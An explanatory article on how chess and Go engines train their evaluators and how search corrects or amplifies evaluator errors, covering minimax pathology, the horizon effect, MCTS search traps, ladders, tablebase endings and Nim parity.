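A training position taken from a game comes with two possible labels, the score from the engine and the final result of the game. The trainer can combine them. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, describes a setting λ that controls the mix:

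target = λ × p + (1 − λ) × z

Here z is the game's result for the player to move (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), and p is the engine's score converted to an expected result on the same scale. One simple conversion is p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−s/4)), where s is the score in pawns.

Suppose a search scored the position at +1.5 pawns, which the conversion turns into p = 0.70, and λ is 0.75. If the player went on to lose, the target is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.53. It would be 0.65 after a draw and 0.78 after a win.

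Suppose also that the network currently forecasts 0.60, and that training minimises the squared difference between forecast and target. After the loss, the target is 0.07 below the forecast, so training lowers the forecast. With λ = 1, the target would be 0.70 regardless of the game's result, so training would raise the forecast.

The developer of the engine Arasan says in the forum thread *NNUE — Newbie Questions* that one training run used λ = 0.75. The developer believed Stockfish was using 1.0 at the time, which is also the value in Sobczyk's sample command.

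A search score is a fairly precise training label, but it carries over the search's own errors. A game result comes from the rules, but a single blunder forty moves after the position can reverse it. McMonigle reports that training a network repeatedly on its own search scores becomes unstable after only a few rounds, but adding game results allows many more. This is probably because the results correct errors that the scores would otherwise pass from one round to the next.

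### Playing out captures first

Stockfish doesn't simply stop at a fixed depth and run the network on the position it reaches, because that position may be in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last move of a line is a white queen taking a pawn that another black pawn protects. An evaluator that counts a queen as nine points and a pawn as one would put White one point ahead, but Black's next move takes the queen and leaves White eight points behind.

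Chess engines deal with this using quiescence search, a small extra search that considers mainly captures. It continues until the position is quiet, with no important capture pending, and only then uses the evaluator's score. Because captures are optional, the player to move may also decline to capture and accept the current score. In the example, Black compares being one pawn behind with being eight ahead and takes the queen. Without this extra search, an engine may also choose moves that only delay a loss until after the search stops, which programmers call the horizon effect.

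Lombardo points out that with quiescence search, most positions the evaluator has to score will be quiet, so the training positions should be quiet too. He trained his own networks only on quiet positions. Stockfish's trainer has a similar filter that skips positions where the best move is a capture and, according to Arasan's developer, positions where the king is in check.

Sobczyk gives a more practical reason for the filter. Networks don't handle positions with tactical captures well, and training on these positions makes the networks worse. He doesn't know why, and he calls the filter "not an ideal solution". The networks' small size may be part of the reason, because the value of such a position can depend on an exact sequence of exchanges, and a network with 32 outputs in each of its later layers has little capacity to calculate one.

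The filter and the quiescence search together make the positions the network scores during play more like those it trained on. Few other programs that use a learned evaluator can keep playing out moves until they reach a familiar kind of input. The match is still incomplete. A position can pass the filter even when a quiet move threatens to win a piece. A quiet position can also be unlike anything in the training data, as many fortresses are.

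### Choosing the training games

Filtering only removes positions, so developers also have to decide which games to collect them from. Apostol asked whether games of random moves would work, since they are quick to produce. McMonigle had not tried it but believed that a developer of Koivisto, another engine, had seen poor results. Random play soon leaves one side hopelessly behind, and alpha-beta search discards such positions almost at once, so it hardly matters whether the network can tell a loss by ten pawns from a loss by fifteen.

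The usual compromise, he writes, is to play about four random plies and then let the engine play both sides at a fixed depth. The random opening supplies variety, and the engine's moves keep most games reasonable. Another programmer, in *Generating original training data*, started from a network with random weights and used self-play with seven or eight random opening moves. After that, each move came from a search limited to about 5,000 positions. The first five to ten rounds took a few hours each and brought very large gains. The next ten took days or weeks each.

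Some developers also chose training positions because the evaluator got them wrong. A participant in Apostol's thread says that the best recent Stockfish networks were trained on Leela games and on positions where the network's immediate score differed from the score after a search. These positions focus the training on mistakes that a search can find.

The order of the training data also matters. Sobczyk reports that Leela's data works better for retraining a network that first learned from shallow Stockfish searches than for training one from scratch, so the weaker Stockfish labels are still useful after better ones become available. He can't explain this difference either. Perhaps the shallow scores are easier for a small network to learn first.

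It is harder to say how much Leela's data added. A forum thread titled *Leela data worth +20 elo* gives an informal estimate. Stockfish 14, the first release after the switch, rated 77 points above Stockfish 13 in one of the wiki's tournaments. But Stockfish's developers noted that the release also brought a larger network and a refined search, so the data can account for only part of the gain.

Even careful comparisons of training data are noisy. Networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights differ measurably in strength, and Sobczyk warns that one training run per dataset is not enough. Training loss can't replace games as a measure of strength, because it changes with the dataset and the filter. Most of the evidence about training data therefore comes from developers' experience, while the evidence about search comes from thousands of games.

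### What depth adds

The wiki's tests of Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 show how much a fixed network gains from more search. Stockfish 17's time was fixed at either 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move or 60 seconds plus 0.6, while Stockfish 14 had one to eight times as much. The table gives Stockfish 17's lead in Elo.

| Time for Stockfish 14 | Lead in 10-second games | Lead in 60-second games |
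|---|---|---|
| Same | 165 | 164 |
| 4 times | 42 | 88 |
| 6 times | 7 | 63 |
| 8 times | −18 | 46 |

With the same network and eight times as long to think, Stockfish 14 gained 183 Elo in the fast games and 118 in the slower ones. These games began from openings that favoured one side, which testers use to reduce draws. From balanced openings, the gains were 123 and 64. More search helped in every case, but less when the engine already had more time.

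rebel13.nl's *Experiments* measured the gain from each extra ply directly, by playing Stockfish 9 against a copy that searched one ply deeper. This version from 2018 still had a handwritten evaluator, so the exact figures may not hold for a network.

| Depths compared | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 20 |
| 6 and 7 | 207 |
| 10 and 11 | 170 |
| 14 and 15 | 70 |
| 20 and 21 | 29 |
| 25 and 26 | 31 |

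The small gain at the top of the table probably comes from the way Stockfish searches. A search to "depth 20" drops most moves early, searches others to fewer than 20 plies, and follows forcing moves such as checks further. According to the wiki, Stockfish 17 searches about 357 million positions to reach depth 49 from the start of a game, equivalent to considering only 1.5 moves at each ply, when a typical position offers about 35. Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many positions to reach the same nominal depth, so depths are comparable only within one version.

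The same figures show how much smaller a labelling search is than a playing search. Stockfish 14 examined about 10,600 positions to reach depth 9 from the starting position, and 9.7 million to reach depth 25. In rebel13.nl's tests of Stockfish 9, the gains from the sixteen steps between those depths add up to about 1,280 Elo. Adding up results from matches between near-identical versions probably exaggerates the total, but searching deeper during play clearly makes the engine much stronger.

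The network only approximates the nine-ply search scores it is trained on. If it reproduced them exactly, a 16-ply search using it would be equivalent to a 25-ply search without it. The filter also leaves out many of the positions where exact calculation matters most. From the labels, the network can mostly learn features that last for many moves, such as the safety of a king or the quality of a pawn structure. The search at play time has to work out the captures and threats in the position on the board.

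Stockfish 18 also adjusts the network's scores during a search, using a "correction history" based on patterns found earlier in that search. The developers credit this and other refinements with better handling of stalemates and fortresses.

A tablebase, a database of exact results for positions with very few pieces, lets us compare an engine's play with perfect play. The wiki reports how much each version of Stockfish gained in fast games from access to a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces. Stockfish 11, the last release with only a handwritten evaluator, gained about 16 Elo. The next three, all with networks, gained between 7 and 11, and Stockfish 15 gained less than 3. By then, exact knowledge of these endings added almost nothing to Stockfish's strength in ordinary games, although this test would barely detect errors in endings that seldom occur.

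## When does search correct an evaluator's errors, and when does it amplify them?

An evaluator that misjudges one position in a hundred makes ten thousand mistakes in a search of a million positions, yet Stockfish 9 gained strength from every extra ply in the tests described above. Search must therefore keep most of these mistakes from affecting the choice of move. It does so in a few ways, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold.

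### How search removes errors

Some lines of play reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the score. A program can use these lines to prove a win without searching every move. It needs one good move at each of its own turns and an answer to every reply. If every position offers ten moves and the search looks six plies ahead, the proof covers 10³ = 1,000 of the million final positions. Errors in the scores of the other 999,000 don't affect the proof.

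Exact results also help when they don't determine the game's outcome. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, considers a player with three possible moves. One leads to a certain draw, another to a certain loss, and the evaluator scores the third at 0. The player is sure of at least a draw, whatever the third move's true value.

Search also applies the evaluator to later positions, which are often easier to judge. Nau measured this in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), using an artificial game where one of two moves wins and the other loses. A simple evaluator picked the winning move 59% of the time with fifteen moves to go and 95% of the time with three to go.

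Averaging reduces errors if they are independent, meaning that an overestimate in one position doesn't make an overestimate in another more likely. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, the average of N scores has a standard error of σ/√N. For 4,096 scores, this is σ/64.

### The optimizer's curse

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, because the top option usually ranks first partly because of its real value and partly because of an error in its favor. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest of the three averages 0.85.

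The overestimate is smaller when one option is clearly best. With true values one unit apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average and belongs to the best option 73% of the time. With values three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error that had made the original numbers too low.

Now suppose there are 100 options, and both their true values and the errors in their scores follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). A score is the sum of a value and an error, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.508, so the highest score averages 2.508 × 1.414 = 3.55. Values and errors contribute equally to the spread of scores, so half of a high score is error on average. The winning option is therefore worth only about 1.77.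 The same calculation works for other numbers of options:

| Options | Highest score | True value of that option | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In this model, more options make the winner's score less trustworthy, but they still lead to a better choice.

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the example, this halves every score and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 becomes 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 becomes 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8. The search cannot make this adjustment if the evaluator returns only a single number.

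Rare, very large errors can also cancel the benefit of having more options. Suppose one option in 1,000 is worth 0 but always scores 10. The search will choose such an option whenever it finds one. The chance that n options include none is 0.999^n, and multiplying this by the true values in the table gives the expected value of the choice. It is 1.08 for 10 options, 1.60 for 100, 0.84 for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000. A wider search therefore helps until it becomes likely to find the evaluator's worst mistakes.

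Picking the highest-scoring item from a list favours overestimates. If two items are worth 0 and their scores have independent standard normal errors, the higher score averages +0.56. Search in two-player games partly offsets this bias because the opponent also chooses. Suppose the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and all four resulting positions are worth 0, with the same errors in their scores. The search takes the lower score after each move and then the higher of those two. The result averages −0.10 because the opponent's choices favour underestimates.

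In 1994, Beal and a colleague found that minimax search can help even if the evaluator returns random numbers. The optimizer's curse probably explains this. A player with more moves has more random numbers to choose from, and the highest of 30 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.04, compared with 1.54 for the highest of 10. The search therefore favours positions with many available moves, which tend to be good in chess.

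### Errors that many positions share

Averaging works much less well when errors are related. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average of N scores is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. The table gives the standard error of the average as a multiple of σ.

| Scores averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
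| 256 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

If the errors in an evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.5, averaging thousands of scores is no better than averaging two with independent errors. A correlation of only 0.01 makes the average's error more than six times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. These figures are only a guide, because they assume equal weights and tree search doesn't weight all positions equally. But the positions in a search tree share most of their pieces or stones, so the evaluator's errors on them are bound to be related.

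Suppose a Go program must defend a group at once or lose the game. The true values are +1 for defending and −1 for playing elsewhere. The evaluator wrongly scores the group as safe in every position where the group is still on the board. It gives defending 0.80 and playing elsewhere 0.85, because playing elsewhere gains a little territory. A thousand visits to each move will leave the averages about where they started, since every position searched contains the same misjudged group.

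The search also uses this evaluator to choose the opponent's replies. Attacking a group that the evaluator scores as safe looks like a wasted move, so the simulated opponent usually plays elsewhere. The error disappears only if some line of play reaches the capture, or gets close enough for the evaluator to recognise it.

More sampling can't remove this kind of error. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues, 2013) studies games with dice, where a program can average over a random sample of rolls instead of trying them all. It proves that with enough samples, the estimate comes close to the value a full search to the same depth would return. That value depends on the evaluator's scores at the depth limit, so it includes the evaluator's errors.

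### Searching deeper and choosing worse

Around 1980, several researchers tried to calculate the benefit of minimax search, which gives the same result as alpha-beta search but doesn't skip any positions. Their calculations showed that deeper search should make decisions worse, an effect now called minimax pathology.

In Beal's model, every position is either won or lost for the player to move, and the evaluator misjudges each one independently with a small probability p. Suppose every position offers two moves. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. The share of lost positions, k, is the same at every depth only if k = (1 − k)², which gives k = 0.382.

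A lost position looks won if the evaluator misjudges either of the two positions below it, so the chance of error is about 2p. A won position with only one winning move looks lost if the evaluator misjudges that move, which has probability p. These positions make up 2 × 0.382 × 0.618 = 0.472 of the total. If both moves win, one error does no harm. The error rate after searching one ply is therefore

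0.382 × 2p + 0.472 × p = 1.24p.

Each further ply multiplies the error rate by 1.24, so a rate of 0.1% grows to about 0.8% after ten plies. With 40 moves per position, the factor is 2.82. Beal called the result "disappointing" because programmers already knew that deeper search worked in practice.

Nau showed the effect in a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares randomly marked 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, with one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1 and loses if it is a 0. The evaluator counts the remaining 1s, which is a reasonable guide to who is winning.

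Nau also built an "incremental" version with the same moves and evaluator, but in which the squares' values are not independent. Each branch of the game tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a final square is marked 1 if the sum along the path to it is positive. Positions reached by similar paths therefore tend to have similar values. The table shows how often a search found the winning move with 14 moves left. Nau calculated the figures for Pearl's game exactly and estimated the others from 3,200 simulated games.

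| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

At depth 12 in Pearl's game, the program chooses no better than chance, but one ply deeper it always chooses correctly. The evaluator becomes much more accurate towards the end of this game, but not enough to offset the errors that the extra plies add.

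### Why chess mostly escapes

A chess move changes little on the board, so most neighbouring positions have similar values, as they do in Nau's incremental game. Beal gave the same explanation in 1982, and Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko note that Bratko and Gams reached it at the same time.

Beal checked the idea on chess endings with a king and pawn against a king, where the result of every position is known. With the pawn on a rook's file, all available moves led to the same result in 17,773 of 20,643 positions, or 86%. He would have expected about 25% if results were scattered at random. For pawns on the central files, he estimated that about 70% of groups of sibling positions were clustered in this way. With this figure, error in the two-move version of his model falls by about 25% per ply instead of rising by 24%.

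Pearl's explanation was that real games can end early. In chess, some lines end in checkmate well before the search reaches its depth limit, and their scores are exact. Deeper searches find more of these lines. Pearl calculated that without such endings, an evaluator would have to become more than 50% more accurate at each level to avoid pathology, and most evaluators don't improve that much.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) reports an experiment from the 1980s that tested this explanation on Pearl's game. Abramson compared the evaluator that counts 1s with a version that also recognised some patterns as forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s. In each set of 100 random games, one player looked only at its next moves and the other searched deeper. Wherever deeper search hurt the plain evaluator, it didn't hurt the improved one. The patterns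 covered only some of the forced wins, so exact knowledge of some positions was enough to prevent pathology in these tests.

Later work suggests that the early models were also too crude because they allowed only wins and losses. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko used real numbers for both true values and scores, and deeper search did not make results worse in their experiments. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek et al., 2005) argues that pathology disappears if errors become less likely at greater search depths, even if the game tree has no other special properties. But Nau's evaluator also became more accurate near the end of the game, and search was still pathological, so the improvement apparently has to be large enough for the kind of game.

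Even in real games, searching deeper sometimes leads to worse decisions. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found such situations in all three games. The effect was strongest where there were many possible moves, neighbouring positions had unrelated values, and the evaluator used few distinct scores. An engine's overall rating could easily hide these cases, because the engine gains from deeper search almost everywhere else.

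### The horizon effect

The chess programmer Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in the 1970s. It arises when a search can push a loss just past its depth limit.

Suppose Black has a trapped bishop, worth three points, and the search looks four plies ahead. If Black plays normally, White spends one move attacking the bishop and takes it on the fourth ply, for a score of −3. Black can instead push a pawn that attacks White's queen. White takes the pawn, which delays the bishop's capture until the sixth ply, beyond the search's limit. This line scores −1, so the engine chooses it. Black then loses the bishop anyway and is four points down.

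A six-ply search shows that this pawn was wasted. But if Black has a second pawn to give up in the same way, doing so delays the loss until the eighth ply, beyond the search's reach. That line scores −2, which looks better than −3, but Black ends up five points down, so the deeper search has chosen worse than the shallow one. As with the optimizer's curse, the program picks the line with the best score, which here is the line whose score is most wrong. Quiescence search catches many simpler cases, but not this one, because White still needs a quiet move before taking the bishop.

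### Search traps and averaging

Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, but its averages can hide a single strong reply. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move. The evaluator scores the position after 29 of them at +0.30 for the player, and the remaining reply wins immediately for the opponent, which scores −1. If the search visits each reply equally often, the move averages (29 × 0.30 − 1)/30 = 0.26. A safe alternative scores 0.20, so the search prefers the losing move. A minimax search would score the losing move at −1 once it reached the winning reply.

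Tree search should correct this by giving more visits to the opponent's best reply. Once that reply receives more than about 8% of the visits, the average for the losing move drops below 0.20. The correction may take a long time if the policy network gives the reply a very low probability, or if the win depends on several unlikely moves in a row.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) called such positions "search traps". They argued that UCT, then the most widely used form of MCTS, tends to misjudge shallow traps, in which the opponent has a forced win only a few moves long. Shallow traps are common in chess. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether more search could make UCT's decisions worse.

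They generated artificial games in which every position is won or lost. From a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the "critical rate". This rate ranges from 0, where every move keeps the win, to 1, where only one does. To imitate a real evaluator, they drew each position's score from the distribution of scores that Stockfish gives to won or lost chess positions. For each setting, they created 500 games and compared UCT's decisions after 10 to 100,000 search steps.

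At γ = 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions in every setting tested. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position or the search explored widely, and at γ = 0.5 it almost never happened. A similar problem occurred with minimax search when γ was about 0.7 or higher.

They also proved that with γ = 1 and a large enough exploration constant, UCT's decisions get worse even if the evaluator is perfect. A small calculation with γ = 1 and two moves per position shows why. The player can choose between a winning move and a losing move, and the table gives the share of positions below each move that are truly won for that player.

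| Plies below the move | Winning move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The gap between the two moves halves with every ply, so a search that explores all lines equally soon averages over almost the same mixture of wins and losses for both. To avoid this, the search has to spend most of its visits on good play by both sides. The proof uses an unrealistically large exploration constant, about 330 for only 100 search steps, but the effect also appeared in experiments with much lower values.

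Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by searching about 20,000 positions in each of several samples with Stockfish 13. In 40–50% of positions, more than nine out of ten alternative moves appeared to reverse the result. The true share is probably lower, because they ignored draws and counted any change in the sign of the score as a reversal, even a change from +0.1 to −0.1 in a drawn position. They left open whether more search makes UCT worse in real games.

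A comparison across 22 board games also suggests that averaging can weaken search. Cohen-Solal (2025), in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, used learned evaluators and gave every program ten seconds per move. In all 22 games, an MCTS program using those evaluators, which averages their evaluations, did worse than both alpha-beta and a minimax search that always extends the most promising line. But the MCTS program had no policy network to suggest moves, so the result doesn't apply directly to AlphaZero or KataGo. The evaluators had also been trained with a minimax-type search, which may have favoured the other programs.

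Cohen-Solal improved the best minimax program by having it play the move it had explored most often, much as AlphaGo does, instead of the one with the highest final score.

### When more search should help

More search should help when the extra positions provide information that the evaluator couldn't get from the current one. The clearest case is a tactical chess position where a forced sequence wins a piece within a few moves. The search can follow the sequence to its end, where even a simple evaluator can count the material.

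For positions that the evaluator has to judge by itself, more search should help if:

- its scores are more accurate deeper in the tree, by enough to outweigh the errors that each extra ply adds;
- its errors differ between lines, so that better information from one line can correct another;
- the search gives enough attention to the opponent's strongest replies, including those that look bad at first;
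- searching more widely doesn't mainly turn up unusual positions that the evaluator greatly overrates.

Programmers can rarely check these conditions directly, but they can measure the effect of search. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the quality of decisions against the amount of search before relying on a longer search in a new application. The plot should show different kinds of position separately, because a program that gains from search in ordinary chess can still fail on puzzles such as fortresses, as AlphaZero did. In a fortress, the side with extra pieces can move them around for dozens of moves without making progress. If the evaluator scores all the resulting positions as winning, searching a few moves further only adds positions with the same error.

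## Which ordinary positions do engine evaluators misjudge?

Fortresses are one of several kinds of position that strong engines misjudge even when no opponent has trained to exploit them. Researchers have found others by studying lost games, comparing engines' choices with exact answers, looking for scores that contradict each other, and examining the networks' internals. Most of these errors occur in positions that rarely come up in training, and a longer search corrects many of them, though it helps much less with fortresses. In Nim, a network trained like AlphaZero failed to learn the winning rule at all on a larger board.

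### Mistakes in play

AlphaGo lost only the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Lee's 78th move in that game was a wedge, a stone played between two enemy stones. According to a comment in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis said AlphaGo had given this move a probability below 1 in 10,000. Under the selection rule for tree search with C = 1, such a move gets an exploration bonus of 0.1 only after the search has visited the position a million times, so AlphaGo probably spent very little time searching the wedge before Lee played it.

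AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but Hassabis reported that the program's estimate of its chances didn't fall until around move 87. One participant in the thread suggested that AlphaGo had little earlier analysis to reuse, because it hadn't predicted the wedge, and that it took no extra time over its reply. Another doubted that more time would have helped, since the estimate stayed high for eight more moves. The second view seems stronger, because AlphaGo searched again at each of its turns, from positions closer to the consequences, and still didn't find the problem. The position was also hard for people, and at least one professional who watched the game missed the better reply.

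The thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* summarises a talk that June in which Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, gave two tentative explanations. The answer may have been too deep in the tree for the search to reach, or the evaluator's training set may have contained too few similar positions. Both could be true, because an evaluator that recognised the danger would not have needed the search to reach the outcome. Huang said that the latest version played the position correctly, and one listener had the impression that more training had fixed it. Someone in the audience asked how many similar weaknesses remained, but we can't infer that from correct play in one position.

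Ladders are a more systematic weakness. In a ladder, the attacker reduces a string to one liberty, the defender extends it to get a second, and the attacker takes that away too. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag until the string reaches the edge of the board and is captured, though a friendly stone in its path can save it. Every move is forced, so beginners learn to follow the diagonal by eye. Ladders are harder for an evaluator, because one stone on the far side of the board can reverse a result dozens of moves away.

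*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero, often mishandled ladders. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether Go networks contain the information needed to handle them. The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladders from games on the Go server Tygem, half ending in escape and half in capture. They froze a trained network and trained only a small added output to predict whether the threatened stones escape. This output can succeed only if the rest of the network already represents something about the ladder. They concluded that programs of this type struggle to recognise ladders fully.

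*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) reports a similar result for two Go networks. Ladders were by far the hardest to detect of the four board patterns tested for in the networks' internal activity. They were easier to detect in the network trained by reinforcement learning than in the one trained to imitate people, which often misplayed ladders.

Some developers have given the network information about ladders instead of waiting for it to learn them. AlphaGo received hand-designed ladder information as part of its input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that KataGo runs a separate, hand-written ladder calculation and gives the result to the network. Ladders are among the most common patterns in Go, so rarity can't fully explain this weakness. But strong players seldom play out a ladder that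 fails, so training games probably contain few complete examples. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders without such help, though only late in training, so these networks can learn them, but with difficulty.

### Endings with exact answers

On a full-sized Go board, researchers can compute exact answers only for selected problems. The 2025 study of life-and-death solvers analyses 83 solved problems. Chess tablebases give exact answers for every position with few pieces, so researchers can test evaluators on many more positions.

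Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with perfect play in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They used only positions where the choice of move affects the result, about 20.7 million in all. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win still counted as correct. They tested a strong network from 2021 and an early version of it that had received only 60 updates since random play. Adding up the nine endings gives these error rates:

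| Network | Policy without search | 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Search removed about 11 of every 12 mistakes by the early network and 66 of every 67 by the strong one. The strong network's evaluator was probably better too, so its search used more reliable scores.

Haque and colleagues found that Leela's remaining errors were concentrated in unusual positions. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws. Without search, the strong network chose a losing move in 2% of these draws, compared with an error rate of 0.15% in the winning positions. With 1,600 visits, the error rate in the draws fell to about 0.001%. In general, the network made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare. However, the study measured rarity in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, so the evidence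 for a link with training is indirect.

In a few positions, search temporarily made Leela's choice worse. In one, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, but the evaluator scored the king move higher, at 0.15 against 0.11, and with up to 1,600 visits Leela played the king move. The search then went deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 visits onwards Leela played the pawn move. Without a tablebase, a user who stopped at 1,600 visits could not have known that the search had replaced a correct move with a mistake. In another position, both the policy and the evaluator preferred a drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 visits to reject it.

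### Nim and parity

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You can tell who is winning by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making all the columns even.

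Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The eights and ones columns are odd, so the player to move can win. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes every column even.

The rule depends on parity, that is, on whether a count is odd or even. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on this starting position and on larger ones with additional heaps of 11 and 13. They then checked how often the evaluator correctly told won positions from lost ones:

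| Heaps | Possible positions | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because an evaluator that called every five-heap position won would also be right 90% of the time. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. With seven heaps, the evaluator clearly failed. It scored the positions after the first move close to zero, and the policy gave all the legal moves similar probabilities. A search with more than 4 million visits didn't settle on any of the starting position's three winning moves.

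Parity is hard to learn because partial information is useless. An evaluator that sees only half of a chessboard can still make a reasonable guess, since the side with extra pieces there usually has the advantage overall. But if one digit of a parity problem is hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a network can do no better than chance, however well it reads the others. Training improves a network in small steps that each have to reduce its error a little, and learning part of the parity rule barely reduces it.

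Small errors also build up instead of cancelling. Suppose a network reads each of n digits correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It gets the parity right if the number of misread digits is even, which has probability

(1 + 0.8^n) / 2.

This is 66% for five digits, 55% for ten and 51% for twenty.

The training labels also depend on parity. Nim has no draws, so every mistake by the player who is winning gives the other player a winning position. A game's result is therefore the right label for an earlier position only if the number of such mistakes in the rest of the game is even. Weak players make many mistakes, so the labels from their games are close to random. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network only guessing at the parity of moderately long strings of digits. Improving the network through self-play requires better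 labels, which only a better network can produce.

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on five heaps to separate the effect of parity from other causes. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that store a separate entry for each position. The table for choosing moves became about twice as accurate as the policy network, but the table of values was no more accurate than the evaluator. This result supports their explanation much better for the policy than for the evaluator. In the second, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. That game is also much simpler in other ways, so the second experiment doesn't fully isolate parity.

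The programs were also small. They used a recurrent network, which reads the board as a sequence, and 50 to 100 visits per move. Zhou and Riis accept that a design more suited to the game might do better. Their results show that this kind of training can fail on a game with a very simple solution, but not that every network would fail.

Search corrected some of the errors in Nim. In one six-heap position, the four moves with the highest policy probabilities all lost, but after 65,536 visits the search was focused mostly on the only winning move. In a five-heap position, however, the policy gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. The evaluator correctly scored this move as a loss, yet the winning move received only about nine of 4 million visits.

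Chess has similar positions, mostly endings where a player would prefer not to move. Zhou and Riis built one that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy rated a losing pawn move above the winning move, but its evaluator scored the winning move correctly as soon as the search tried it, so the search corrected the error within a few visits. But in a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves and didn't find it even with more than a million visits. An alpha-beta search would typically find such a checkmate almost immediately.

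### Scores that contradict each other

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, but some errors show up without one. If the rules guarantee that two positions have the same value and an engine gives them different scores, at least one of the scores is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this idea to test Leela in four ways:

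- They swapped the two players' pieces and mirrored the board.
- They played the only legal move in positions that had just one. Such a move can't change who is winning.
- They played the move that Leela recommended. If it is the best move, the expected result should stay the same.
- They rotated and reflected boards without pawns, where direction doesn't matter.

The first three tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The fourth used 200,000 artificial positions because positions without pawns are rare in real games. Leela searched each position with 400 visits and scored it from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

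| Test | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Players swapped | 0.07% | under 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Rotated or reflected | 6.1% | 0.09% |

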